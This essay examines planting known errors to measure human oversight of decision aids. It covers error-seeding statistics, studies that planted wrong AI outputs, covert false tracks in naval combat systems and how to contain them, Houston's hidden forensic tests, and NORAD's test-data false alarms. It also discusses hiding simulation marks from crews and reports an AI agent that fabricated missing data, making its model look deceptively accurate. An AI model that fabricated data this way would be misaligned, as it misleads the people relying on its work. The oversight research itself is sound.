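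When the numbers are small, finding one more or one fewer planted error can change the estimate a lot. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force that credits the method to Harlan Mills, gives the example of a program with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. A tester finds 25 errors. If six of them are planted, the estimate is 63 real errors. If five are planted, it is 80, which is correct, and if four are planted, it is 105.

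The report also questions the assumption that all errors are equally hard to find, which it says "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". Some errors are much easier to find than others, whoever is looking. If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, the method overstates how well people catch real errors. Suppose a crew catches 90 percent of planted cues but only five of its ten real errors. The formula would estimate a total of between five and six real errors, and the commander would conclude that the crew had missed perhaps one when it had missed five.

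Experiments with software give the assumption mixed support. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test on 17 Pascal programs that different programmers wrote to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Planted and real errors both ranged from easy to very hard to find, so the two kinds were roughly comparable, but errors of the same type were not equally hard. Occasionally, a planted error also corrected a real one. The same could happen when testing a crew. If the aid has wrongly labeled a hostile aircraft "friendly", a tester who changes the label to "hostile" to create a false cue will instead make it correct.

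Planted errors can also be too hard to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared three kinds of fault: real ones from a European Space Agency program, ones that experienced engineers had written by hand to be as realistic as possible, and ones that software had generated by simple rules, such as deleting a statement or reversing a condition. Automated tests found the machine-made faults about as easily as the real ones, but the handmade faults seemed harder to find. The real faults came from a single program and the handmade ones from seven others, so differences between the programs may explain some of this result. Airport screeners, by contrast, found projected items more easily than real ones. An expert's opinion that a planted cue looks realistic therefore doesn't guarantee that it is as hard to find as a real error.

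### What one crew's score can show

Each crew in the invented force meets about ten real errors a year. Suppose one crew catches eight of its ten, and investigators later establish that all ten were errors. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true catch rates compatible with that result, runs from 44 to 97 percent, so the crew may be missing more than half of the aid's errors or almost none.

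Planting false cues in 2 percent of recommendations adds about 42 a year for each crew, so it would still take 2.4 years to reach 100. A crew that had caught 80 of them would have an interval of 71 to 87 percent. That is precise enough to be useful, but in that time people leave the crew and engineers change the aid. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, raise the same difficulty for the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of AI in uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They think studies of whether overseers detect wrong outputs would be more informative than a checklist. But such studies are expensive, their results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled whether to repeat them after every software update or change of staff.

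A perfect score on a few dozen planted cues doesn't show that a crew rarely misses errors. A crew that misses one error in ten has about a 4 percent chance of catching 30 in a row, so 30 catches without a miss, which take almost nine months to collect, rule out only miss rates above about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require about 300 catches in a row, which would take seven years.

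Planted cues could reveal that a crew has stopped checking long before they could distinguish a good crew from a fairly good one. At this planting rate, a crew would meet five false cues in about six weeks. A crew that no longer checks would miss all five, whereas a crew that normally catches 80 percent would do so in only about one of every 3,000 sets of five.

Using d′ instead of the catch rate does not remove the shortage of cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would give their model organisation's d′ a standard error of about 0.25. With 400 error-free cases instead of 100, it falls to 0.16. A live crew gets thousands of correct recommendations, so the number of planted cues limits precision. Tracking a decline is harder. In their illustration, a test with 100 cases of each kind would detect the larger differences between organisations but not the loss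 of skill from one period to the next.

### When most of the errors are tests

In the invented force, planting false cues changes what the tester is trying to measure. The programme raises the share of wrong recommendations fivefold, from one in 200 to one in 40, so about four in five of the wrong cues a crew meets are tests. The table shows what happens if the tester plants fewer.

| Share of recommendations planted | Planted cues per crew per year | Tests as a share of wrong cues | Apparent error rate | Time for one crew to meet 100 | Time for all 100 crews together to meet 100 |
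|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 percent | 2 | 17 percent | 0.6 percent | 48 years | 25 weeks |
| 0.5 percent | 10 | 50 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.6 years | 5 weeks |
| 2 percent | 42 | 80 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.4 years | 9 days |

A sensible crew would respond to the higher error rate. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for overruling the aid depends on the odds that its advice is right and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Planting at 2 percent lowers the odds that a recommendation is right from 199 to 1, at the aid's natural error rate, to 39 to 1. If the mistakes are as bad as before, the crew should now overrule the aid on about a fifth of the evidence it would have needed previously. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate will both rise. A complacent crew may therefore look careful because it is responding to an error rate that the tester created.

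Expecting tests may also change how crews check, regardless of the number of errors. People often work differently when they know that someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). To measure this, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has the tester plant one known error and compare results under neutral conditions with results under an explicit audit. Testers could similarly plant the same cues with two groups of military crews, one that expects tests that month and one that has no particular reason to. The difference in their catch rates would show how much of the checking depends on expecting tests.

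*Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) proposes a trial with panels that review funding applications. After a two-week baseline, the researchers would plant errors at weeks 4, 8 and 12, only in applications they had made up. If the reviewers were careful at first just because the trial was new, their catch rate should fall over the twelve weeks. According to the proposal, some of this novelty effect would remain even with a baseline. Reviewers may already feel watched during the baseline itself.

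A supporter of planted cues can reply that the extra checking they cause is itself a benefit. If crews check the aid's advice because any item might be a test, they will also catch some real errors they would otherwise have accepted, and a commander may care more about that than about an uncontaminated statistic. This was also much of Weinberg's case for planting bugs, since a programmer who knows his program contains errors he did not put there has a reason to keep looking.

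The reply is right but incomplete, and it also answers part of the measurement problem. If planting is permanent and its rate never changes, the tester measures the crew under its normal working conditions. The score does not show how the crew would behave without tests, but nobody needs to know that. However, a force would have strong reasons to suspend planting in combat, and if crews know this, the score does not show how they check their aids there, where checking matters most. Extra false alarms also reduce the benefit of planting. If planting raised a crew's false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent, the crew would reject about 100 more good recommendations a year, while it has only ten real errors to catch.

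Recognisable tests spoil the measurement in another way. Suppose 40 percent of planted cues have a giveaway, and a crew catches all of these but only half of the rest. Its measured catch rate is 70 percent, but it would catch only half of real errors of the same difficulty. Spotting giveaways raises the catch rate without making anyone safer, unlike the extra checking that comes from expecting tests.

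### Pooling across crews

The last column of the table suggests that a force could learn how well its crews check in general without making most of the errors they meet artificial. At a planting rate of 0.1 percent, each crew meets only about two planted cues a year and the apparent error rate barely changes, but the whole force meets 208. If crews catch 80 percent of them, the uncertainty in the estimated catch rate is about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more if crews differ widely.

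Pooling would also let the tester compare catch rates between conditions, such as busy watches, when complacency is more likely, and quiet ones. But he would need enough cues in each group and would have to plant some during busy watches, the worst time to do so.

Pooled results don't show how individual crews perform. If ninety crews caught 89 percent of false cues and ten caught none, the average would still be 80 percent. Ranking crews by score would be unreliable, because with 42 cues each, 100 equally good crews would probably end the year with about 30 percentage points between the best and worst scores through luck alone. If a commander retrained the bottom ten, most of them would improve the following year regardless of the quality of the training. Even airport researchers, who have hundreds of tests per screener, want scores to be very reliable before anyone uses them to judge an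 individual.

The invented force also meets about 1,040 real errors a year. If investigators can work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, they can calculate a force-wide catch rate without planting any cues. They could also compare that rate with the catch rate for planted cues. A crew that was checking would catch both kinds at similar rates, so a higher rate for planted cues could mean that they are too easy or recognisable. Planted cues are most useful where it is hard to establish afterwards whether real recommendations were right, but that is also where testers have the least evidence that planted cues resemble real errors.

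### Seeded errors in studies of AI oversight

Few experiments have planted wrong advice from an AI system and recorded how often experts noticed. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did so with an AI that scored teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points out of five. They told participants that the AI could be wrong and to verify its scores, but not that any errors were deliberate.

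The researchers analysed 26 planted errors after dropping eight as invalid. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the scores that the AI had got right. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1. Under the standard model, the experts would have had to reject nearly 40 percent of the correct scores to catch 80 percent of the false ones. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors, so a different choice of errors could have raised or lowered the overall catch rate.

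Several features of the study probably made the errors easier to catch than they would be in service. The participants had already scored each video without help, so they had their own opinion before they saw the AI's. The researchers had left out errors that nobody could verify from the video, and they had altered 34 of 120 scores, a far higher share than any commander would plant. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, unlike whether an aircraft is an airliner. The experts' own unaided scores agreed only moderately with one another, and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which answers were right. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable differences of opinion.

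Dong and colleagues also found that noticing an error often had little effect on what people did. Participants revised 21 percent of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17 percent where it was correct. They may have been content with their earlier scores. A crew usually has no earlier decision to fall back on, and doubting a label protects nobody if the crew fires anyway. A military tester would therefore have to record what the crew did as well as what it suspected.

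Researchers can also test people without falsifying the aid's output, by choosing a task that the aid is known to get wrong. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an AI agent and data that did not record who had left. The researchers had found beforehand that the agent, on its own, would invent the missing information from the same variables that it then used to predict it. This makes the model look extremely accurate, but the accuracy is meaningless. Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and eleven of those models had this flaw. The error was fully realistic because the agent really made it. A force that knew which kinds of track its aid misclassified could test crews with recordings of those tracks, but it could not use this method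 to create a test on demand during a live watch.

Gan and Gan make the fullest proposal for using planted errors to measure oversight. Where real errors are too rare, they would plant known errors in otherwise verified work, then test people with and without their automated checker. Their model uses d′, a measure of how well errors are distinguished from correct work, and treats its square as the sum of the people's and the checker's contributions. In their example, an organisation's d′ squared is 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it, so the checker adds 6.25. The tester also scores the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker could contribute 6.25 but adds only 3 when people use it, people may be deferring to it when they should not, or both may be relying on the same evidence.

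Testing a military crew both with and without its aid would separate two problems that can each produce a low catch rate. A crew that does badly in both conditions may lack skill, while a crew that does well alone but accepts the aid's mistakes is failing to use the skill it has. The test without the aid is needed because a good aid can hide a loss of skill. In the model, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors, but only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. These figures are simulated, and the method is still a proposal, intended for controlled assessments in which switching off a checker endangers nobody.

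They also point out that planted errors measure detection of only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Litvak's results suggest that testers might neglect omissions. Together, his AI systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The closest military equivalent would be an aid that fails to raise an alert, though the result may not hold for people because his reviewers were machines.

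## How a planted cue would be inserted, contained and withdrawn

Suppose a destroyer is on peacetime watch near a busy air route, and a tester wants to know whether its crew would notice if the decision aid labeled an airliner hostile. He picks a scheduled flight that is climbing along its usual route and answering the ship's electronic queries with a civil code. Before he changes anything, he writes down the aircraft's true identity, when the false label will appear, and the evidence on the crew's displays that contradicts it. If nothing the crew could see contradicted the label, they would be right to believe it, and the test could not show whether they had checked.

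The destroyer's tester then has to show the false label to the crew without letting it reach anyone else, and remove it before anyone takes an irreversible step. Navies already put false objects on real displays during declared exercises, and a crime laboratory in Houston has run hidden tests since 2015, but neither practice does everything the tester would need.

### Where the false label could enter

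The ship's computers combine successive radar returns into a track, which is the system's record of one object. The aid labels the track, a data link shares it with other units, and each console displays it. The tester could insert the false cue at any of these stages.

| Where the tester inserts the cue | People who would see it | Machines that would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Everyone aboard who uses the radar picture, and other units if the ship shares the track | Tracking software, the aid, weapon control, the data link, recorders |
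| The aid's output | Everyone aboard who sees the aid's labels, and other units if the ship shares them | Threat-ranking software, weapon control, the data link, recorders |
| The shared tactical picture | Crews of other ships and aircraft, and headquarters ashore | The combat systems of every unit that receives the picture |
| One operator's screen | That operator and anyone looking over his shoulder | That console and its recorder |

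False sensor data would test the most equipment, but it suits this example badly. To make the aid misclassify the airliner, the tester would have to falsify its height, speed or coded reply, and a careful operator would need those same readings to catch the mistake. The aid might also classify the altered track correctly, leaving no false advice for the crew to catch.

Changing only the aid's output leaves intact the evidence the crew would check it against. If the aid identifies an aircraft as an airliner and the tester's software changes that label to "hostile", the crew can still compare the new label with the aircraft's climb, route and transponder code. But other software may also use the label. A program that ranks threats could move the airliner to the top of its list, and a weapon system in automatic mode could fire at it.

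Planting the false label in the shared tactical picture would test whether anyone in a group of ships and headquarters objected to it. The tester would have to watch all of them, and a ship that missed the withdrawal message could keep treating the airliner as hostile.

A false cue is easiest to control if it appears on only one operator's screen, as it does in airport screening software. But a destroyer's crew works as a team, and the operator at the next console would still see the correct label, which would not happen if the aid had really failed. The crew might catch the planted error with that operator's help but miss the same error in a real failure. The best compromise is probably to change the aid's output on all of one crew's consoles and leave every other copy of the track unchanged.

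### Simulated aircraft on real displays

Armed forces already combine real and simulated forces in what they call live, virtual and constructive training. Live participants operate real ships and aircraft, virtual participants use simulators, and a computer generates the constructive ones. In an exercise that Defense News (2023) described, the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* was at a pier in Norfolk, Virginia, but appeared to be operating beside another carrier in European waters. The US Navy can also overlay simulated enemies on the tactical displays of a strike group at sea, and commanders in operations centres ashore can see what the ships see. The Navy spent $1.46 billion on this kind of training between the 2019 and 2023 fiscal years.

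A ship takes part by putting its combat system into training mode. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for the American sea services, the crew follows a set procedure to align its training, communications and combat systems so that they can process real and simulated objects together. The simulated objects arrive by satellite. Two Navy engineering commands tested and approved the arrangement, and had to ensure that it would not cause an accidental weapon release or interfere with safe navigation or flying. Badly aligned systems can become unstable and "fall out of training mode", which is not necessarily dangerous but disrupts the exercise until someone corrects it.

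The Aegis combat system can process real and simulated tracks at the same time, but the self-defence system on carriers and amphibious ships can't, because its designers set out to prevent this. A tester who wanted to plant a synthetic target on a carrier's display would therefore have to get round that barrier.

Accounts disagree on whether simulated targets can reach aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, aircraft can detect only the live environment. As a workaround, a real aircraft playing the enemy can carry a tracking pod, so that ships in training mode see it under a false identity. That false identity is close to a wrong recommendation. But Naval Aviation News' *Navy Fields New LVC Training System Enhancing Readiness, Affordability* (2023) reported that Link Inject-to-Live puts simulated air and surface targets into the weapon systems of F/A-18 and EA-18G jets.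 It also reported that aircrews used the system on thousands of sorties in 2022, including from deployed carriers. The two accounts may describe different things. A squadron can apparently train against its own injected targets, while the Navy was still looking for enough data-link capacity to send pilots the full scenario that the ships see.

The next step is TCTS II, a pod-based system shared by the Navy and the Air Force. *Integrating the Live and Virtual Environments for Development and Training* (Locke, 2022) described trials in which four real aircraft received warnings of simulated radar threats. In eight test flights of a related system, cockpit displays showed simulated aircraft and their missiles, and pilots learned immediately if a simulated missile hit their aircraft.

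At least some ships and aircraft therefore have the technical means to show a crew a convincing false object. *LVC-Enabled Range Technology* (Littler, McLean and Smith, 2019) sets out design rules for such systems. The aircraft must present simulated data as if its own sensors had produced them, and it must be possible to switch the simulation off and isolate the aircraft's systems from it. The paper treats this ability to switch off and isolate the simulation as the foundation for safety and for display modes that let the aircrew tell live data from simulated data. All three authors worked for Collins Aerospace, where Littler was chief engineer for TCTS II, so they had an interest in showing that the technology was practical.

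Their account of mock dogfights shows that these exercises depend heavily on crews knowing what is simulated. Pilots in such training usually have to stay in separate altitude bands until they have seen every opponent with their own eyes. Because they can never see a simulated aircraft, a mix of real and simulated opponents would keep them in their bands indefinitely. One suggestion is for a training officer to announce how many of the approaching aircraft are real, for example by telling the crew that it is "merging with 2 live". The Navy had anticipated the general problem. Allard (2014), in *ONR Training Technologies*, listed design guidelines for simulated objects on live displays, and protocols for flight safety, among the aims of a research programme that ran from 2012 to 2016.

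### A mark that only the crew cannot see

Link 16, the data link that American and allied forces use to exchange tracks, has fields in its track messages for marking a track as simulated or as part of an exercise. The mark works only if the receiving system recognises it and either shows it to the operator or withholds the track from functions that should not use it.

In a declared exercise, the crew can see the mark on a false track, and the equipment reads it too. If the equipment fails to read it, the crew can still remember that an exercise is on. A covert test removes that second safeguard. The crew's consoles must hide the mark, while the weapons, data link, recorders and every other ship still respond to it. If one of those systems fails to read the mark, the people closest to the false track don't know that anything is wrong.

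The mark can also be lost when people talk, because a spoken report carries no hidden field. If the destroyer's crew reports a hostile aircraft by radio, a headquarters that can't see the mark may send fighters, while one that can see it will realise that the crew is under test and may reveal the test by failing to respond. The tester therefore has to control conversations as well as data. A function that can hide a simulation mark from a crew would also be valuable to an enemy.

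### Houston's hidden test cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has dealt with a slower version of this problem. It mixes invented cases in with its analysts' real ones, a test that Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) described as "designed to not look like a test". Most forensic laboratories use only tests that they declare to their analysts, according to Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, although hidden tests are also used in medical and drug testing.

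*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre creates a drink-driving case. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, buys blood with a known alcohol concentration and removes the seller's label. Staff invent a suspect's name, date of birth and driving licence number, and obtain a genuine case number from the police records system. They seal the blood in a standard police kit and submit it through the police property room. If the evidence needs a formal request, they use the name of a real officer who has agreed to this, and tell him afterwards so that he won't expose the test if an analyst calls with a question.

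Since 2017 the laboratory's case software has let the Quality Division hide from everyone else that a sample is a test. The destroyer's tester needs the same kind of selective mark, but on the ship it would have to pass through far more systems. For firearms tests, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff mark bullets with an ultraviolet pen, so that they can tell later which gun fired each one while the examiner sees nothing unusual. On a few bullets, somebody had forgotten the mark or it had rubbed off during the examination, so 12 of 570 conclusions had no known right answer, and the section manager could not work it out by examining the bullets again. If the mark were lost on a ship, the tester would no longer know which track was false.

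The laboratory takes most care to keep invented evidence out of shared databases, its nearest equivalent to the shared tactical picture. It checks unknown DNA profiles against an internal list of its staff and purchased samples, which stops test profiles from entering the national DNA database. Test bullets and cartridge cases arrive in packaging that falsely suggests the police have already entered them in the national ballistics database. For fingerprints, the testers use only property and other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory's normal rules send those prints to the local database alone, where the testers have registered five fictitious people. Analysts who follow the ordinary rules therefore contain the test without knowing it or seeing anything odd.

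Containment also limited what the laboratory could test. When the laboratory extended the programme to DNA and fingerprints in 2016, it said that the complexity of dealing with federal databases had restricted the tests to the early stages of the work (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). The DNA tests later covered analysis and interpretation, but they still do not extend to the national database.

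By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily. They had known about 40 of the tests beforehand and recognised 51 of the other 861, or about 6 percent. In seized-drug cases the rate was 11 percent. Tests were given away by forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a custody record showing that the Quality Division had held the item. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, which encourages them to report what gave the test away. It can't count the tests that analysts recognised but didn't report.

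The testers also made mistakes. The Quality Division once contaminated a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it. A naval tester could make a similar mistake by choosing an aircraft he wrongly believed was an airliner.

The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) still includes blind testing, described there as covering the whole process from the submission of evidence to the final report. The testers can let a case run that far, without interrupting an analyst in the middle of a mistake, because the suspect doesn't exist and the evidence poses no danger in the meantime. On the destroyer, the airliner overhead is real, and the crew's next action may affect its passengers within minutes.

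### Barriers around a live test

The most important protection is a block on weapon release. The safest version would block all the ship's weapons throughout the test, but this would leave the ship defenceless, and the crew could probably tell from the launchers' status that something was going on. Blocking weapons only against the airliner's track would let the crew defend the ship against anything else, but the software would have to follow that track without fail. Littler and colleagues point out that a sensed track sometimes splits, making it unclear which of the resulting tracks the simulated data belong to. If the airliner passed close to another aircraft, the false label could end up on one track and the block on the other. Littler and colleagues propose giving each object a reference that stays with it for as long as the system holds the object.

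The narrow block also has to stay hidden, because an operator who is blocked while preparing an engagement will realise that he is being tested. The system would therefore have to accept every step up to the launch command and reject only that command, which would make the block the only safeguard against a launch by a deceived crew.

The false label is easy to keep off the ship's data link, which can go on sending the correct one, but software can't stop an operator from repeating the false label over the radio. Sending other ships the correct label takes away little realism in the airliner case. If the crew asks a neighbouring ship what it sees, the answer will be an airliner, as it might well be after a genuine failure of the aid. With a synthetic target, the neighbour would see nothing, and crews could come to treat any track that only they hold as a test. That would be dangerous because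 a real missile flying low over the sea may also be visible to only one ship.

A timer aboard the destroyer should also remove the false label automatically. In the Navy's exercises, a ship that loses its satellite connection stops receiving simulated objects. A tester ashore who lost the same connection could not send an order to cancel the label. The length of the timer is a compromise, because a short limit ends the test before slow but careful crews finish checking, while a long one gives a mistake more time to spread. When the time is up, the ship's system must also notify the crew that the label was planted. If the label just changed back to "airliner", the crew could conclude that the aid corrects its own errors and rely on it more.

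Somebody aboard has to know about the test and be able to stop it. This safety observer would listen to the crew as well as watch its displays, since he has to recognise a dangerous decision before anyone enters it into the system. He could be distracted, or misread an experienced crew that acts with few words. His presence can also reveal the test, much as the Quality Division's name in a custody record did in Houston. To avoid this, he would have to stand many watches on which nothing happened, which would take a lot of staff time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that even a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for a programme of hidden tests.

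The system should cancel the test automatically if a real threat appears. It would have to recognise the threat with the same sensors, and perhaps the same aid, as the crew, so a threat that the aid missed would not trigger the cancellation. A very sensitive trigger would stop a test whenever an unidentified aircraft came into range, so most completed tests would come from the quietest hours, when complacency is least likely. Cancelling would also distract the crew at a bad moment, because they would have to take in that one hostile track was false while deciding how to respond to another.

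The observer must withdraw the cue before the crew takes any irreversible step, and a launch is only the last of these. The crew might first warn the airliner by radio, and its pilot might turn into other traffic. The crew might also ask for fighters, or report an attack to a headquarters that puts other forces on alert. The observer therefore needs a list of actions that end the test, starting with the first one that affects anyone outside the ship. A test that ends this early can show whether the crew believed the label, but not whether it would have fired.

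Littler and colleagues describe ways to remove a simulated opponent that look natural to a pilot. It can turn and run, fly straight past and leave, or disappear as if another aircraft had shot it down. A tester could make a synthetic target turn and run to reduce the pressure on a crew before explaining that the target was false. Without that explanation, the crew would go on believing that it had met a real intruder. If the tester has instead put a false label on a real airliner, he cannot make the aircraft turn away and can only correct the label.

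Even after a clean withdrawal, the ship's recordings would still show an aircraft labelled hostile. An intelligence analyst might count it as a real encounter, and engineers who used the recordings to improve the aid might train it on the false label. A navy could keep the original label, mark it as planted and put the correct one beside it. Deleting the entry would be worse, because an investigator may need to know what the crew saw. Houston's manual has a similar rule for custody records. Staff may not change or delete the time of a transfer and must add a comment instead. Handwritten logs and copies that had already left the ship would be harder to correct. The navy would also have to restrict access to the marked records, because crews could study them to learn how to spot a test.

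### When there is no time to withdraw

Withdrawal takes time, and in a fast engagement the tester has to take it from the crew. Suppose the observer needs five seconds to see that the crew is about to act and five to cancel the label, and that everyone who heard about the hostile aircraft needs another fifteen to learn that it was a test and acknowledge this. The times are invented, but 25 seconds is probably optimistic for a busy control room. The crew's time for checking is then whatever remains:

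time left for checking = time until the crew must act − time needed to withdraw

If the destroyer's crew has six minutes to decide about the airliner, stopping the test 25 seconds early loses 7 percent of that time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about one minute. A test under the same conditions would have to stop after 35 seconds, losing 42 percent of the time.

The early stop also distorts the score. A crew that needed 45 seconds to notice the error would still be in time in a real engagement, but the test would end before it spoke. Counting this as a miss makes the crew look worse than it is, while discarding the result leaves only the crews that decided quickly.

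The curve of the earth limits the time available when a missile flies low over the sea. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in roughly 90 seconds. At twice the speed of sound it arrives in about 40, and the crew has to act well before then. After the tester has taken his 25 seconds, the crew would have at most 15 left to look at the track, doubt it and say so.

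The tester could instead let the crew go all the way to the launch command and rely on the weapon block to prevent a launch. This gives a complete result, but the safety of the test depends on one mechanism. In the invented force of 100 crews that plants false cues in 2 percent of recommendations, crews meet 4,160 such cues a year. If they miss a fifth of them, they will try to act on 832. If each of those attempts ended in a launch command and the block failed once in 10,000 times, the force would have about an 8 percent chance each year of firing because of its own test. Planting cues in only 0.1 percent of recommendations would lower the chance to about 0.4 percent a year, which is still high given that the missile might hit an airliner.

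A synthetic target would not remove this danger, because an interceptor fired at a false track can still hit a real aircraft, as happened to the F/A-18 in 2003. The launcher that fired was in automatic mode, so no observer could have heard a decision to fire. A tester would have to confirm the mode of every launcher that could receive the cue before inserting it, and keep checking until the cue was withdrawn.

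## Cases in which test or training data were taken for real

Nobody can predict how often the safeguards that contain a planted cue would fail. But test and training material has been taken for real before, and investigators have recorded which safeguards failed. The best-documented case happened at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that warns of missile attack.

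### NORAD, 9 November 1979

NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combined reports from infrared satellites and ground radars and sent their analysis to three other American command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained that the satellites and the newest radars also sent their data directly to all four posts. Duty officers could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensors' own data.

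When a warning was unclear, the posts conferred at one of three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine the data. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect forces. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the President, but nobody had ever convened one.

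On 9 November, NORAD was testing software on the same computer system that provided live warning. A simulated Soviet attack from the test appeared on the live warning display, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it would have with a real one. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter a detailed account, mostly in a memorandum by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. According to Brown, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

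Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment, and says the test data was transmitted for three minutes.

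By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though neither the President nor Brown was aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists has written that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Bomber crews did go to their aircraft during a later false alarm, in June 1980.

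The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in 1979 software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output inexplicably crossed into the regular warning display. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, had reported that somebody at NORAD loaded the wrong tape. There was a recorded test scenario, but nobody had mistaken it for another tape. Forty years later, UPI (2019) still described the cause as a missile launch drill. Careful labels might prevent a tape mix-up, but not a leak between two parts of one computer system.

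Another well-known part of the story is doubtful. Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Colonel William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three that morning with reports of 250 and then 2,200 missiles. Records in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) show that the Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about a different false alarm. Gates may have confused the two events.

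NORAD's review board never established what had gone wrong. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force's chief of staff that the board had investigated for four months, much as it would an air crash. It ran its last test on 14 February 1980 and could not make the suspect device, which generated and recorded messages, fail in the same way again. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Hartinger wrote that stringent safeguards would prevent a repetition whatever the cause, but it is hard to judge how well they would work when nobody can reproduce the fault.

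Brown acknowledged mistakes, but thought that the several independent paths for warning data, and the good judgement of the people on duty, had corrected the error before it could spread. The record supports him, although he was also giving Carter points to make to Congress, the press and allies. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, was less confident. He thought officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations with Moscow had been in crisis. A warning system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles from submarines near the coast, and officers could have spent all of it finding out that an alarm was false.

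The false alarm also disturbed the Soviet government, which had no part in the test. Four days later, the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and insisted that such errors must never happen. American diplomats then briefed their allies using the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), written within three weeks of the incident. The telegram attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, but according to Sagan there had been no earlier alert.

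### More false warnings in 1980

Brown told Carter that the error could not happen again because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Within four months, people had mistaken test data for real data twice more.

*NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describes a check on 5 March 1980 of PAVE PAWS West, a new radar in California that was not yet in service. A NORAD general was watching. After two successful simulations, the team started another simulation tape, and the radar's computer took one of the simulated targets for a real one. A minute after the tape started, NORAD convened a missile display conference. Officers recognised the error at once, and no forces reacted. The software had failed to keep simulated objects separate from real ones, and the Pentagon had the contractor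 change it. A hidden simulation mark on a planted track would also have to keep the two separate.

The next day, during a test of the warning satellites' data, the ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and its test data went out as real. According to a draft memorandum for the Joint Chiefs, the operator in Australia made the error, but William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, reported that a mistake at Buckley, in Colorado, had led to the wrong order. Again, nobody outside the warning system acted.

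This test had much better safeguards than the one in November. The organisers had told all the users 72 hours in advance. Lights in NORAD's command post showed that a test was in progress, and an open voice line connected everyone involved. They therefore realised immediately what had happened. A covert test has to withhold all of these safeguards from the crew.

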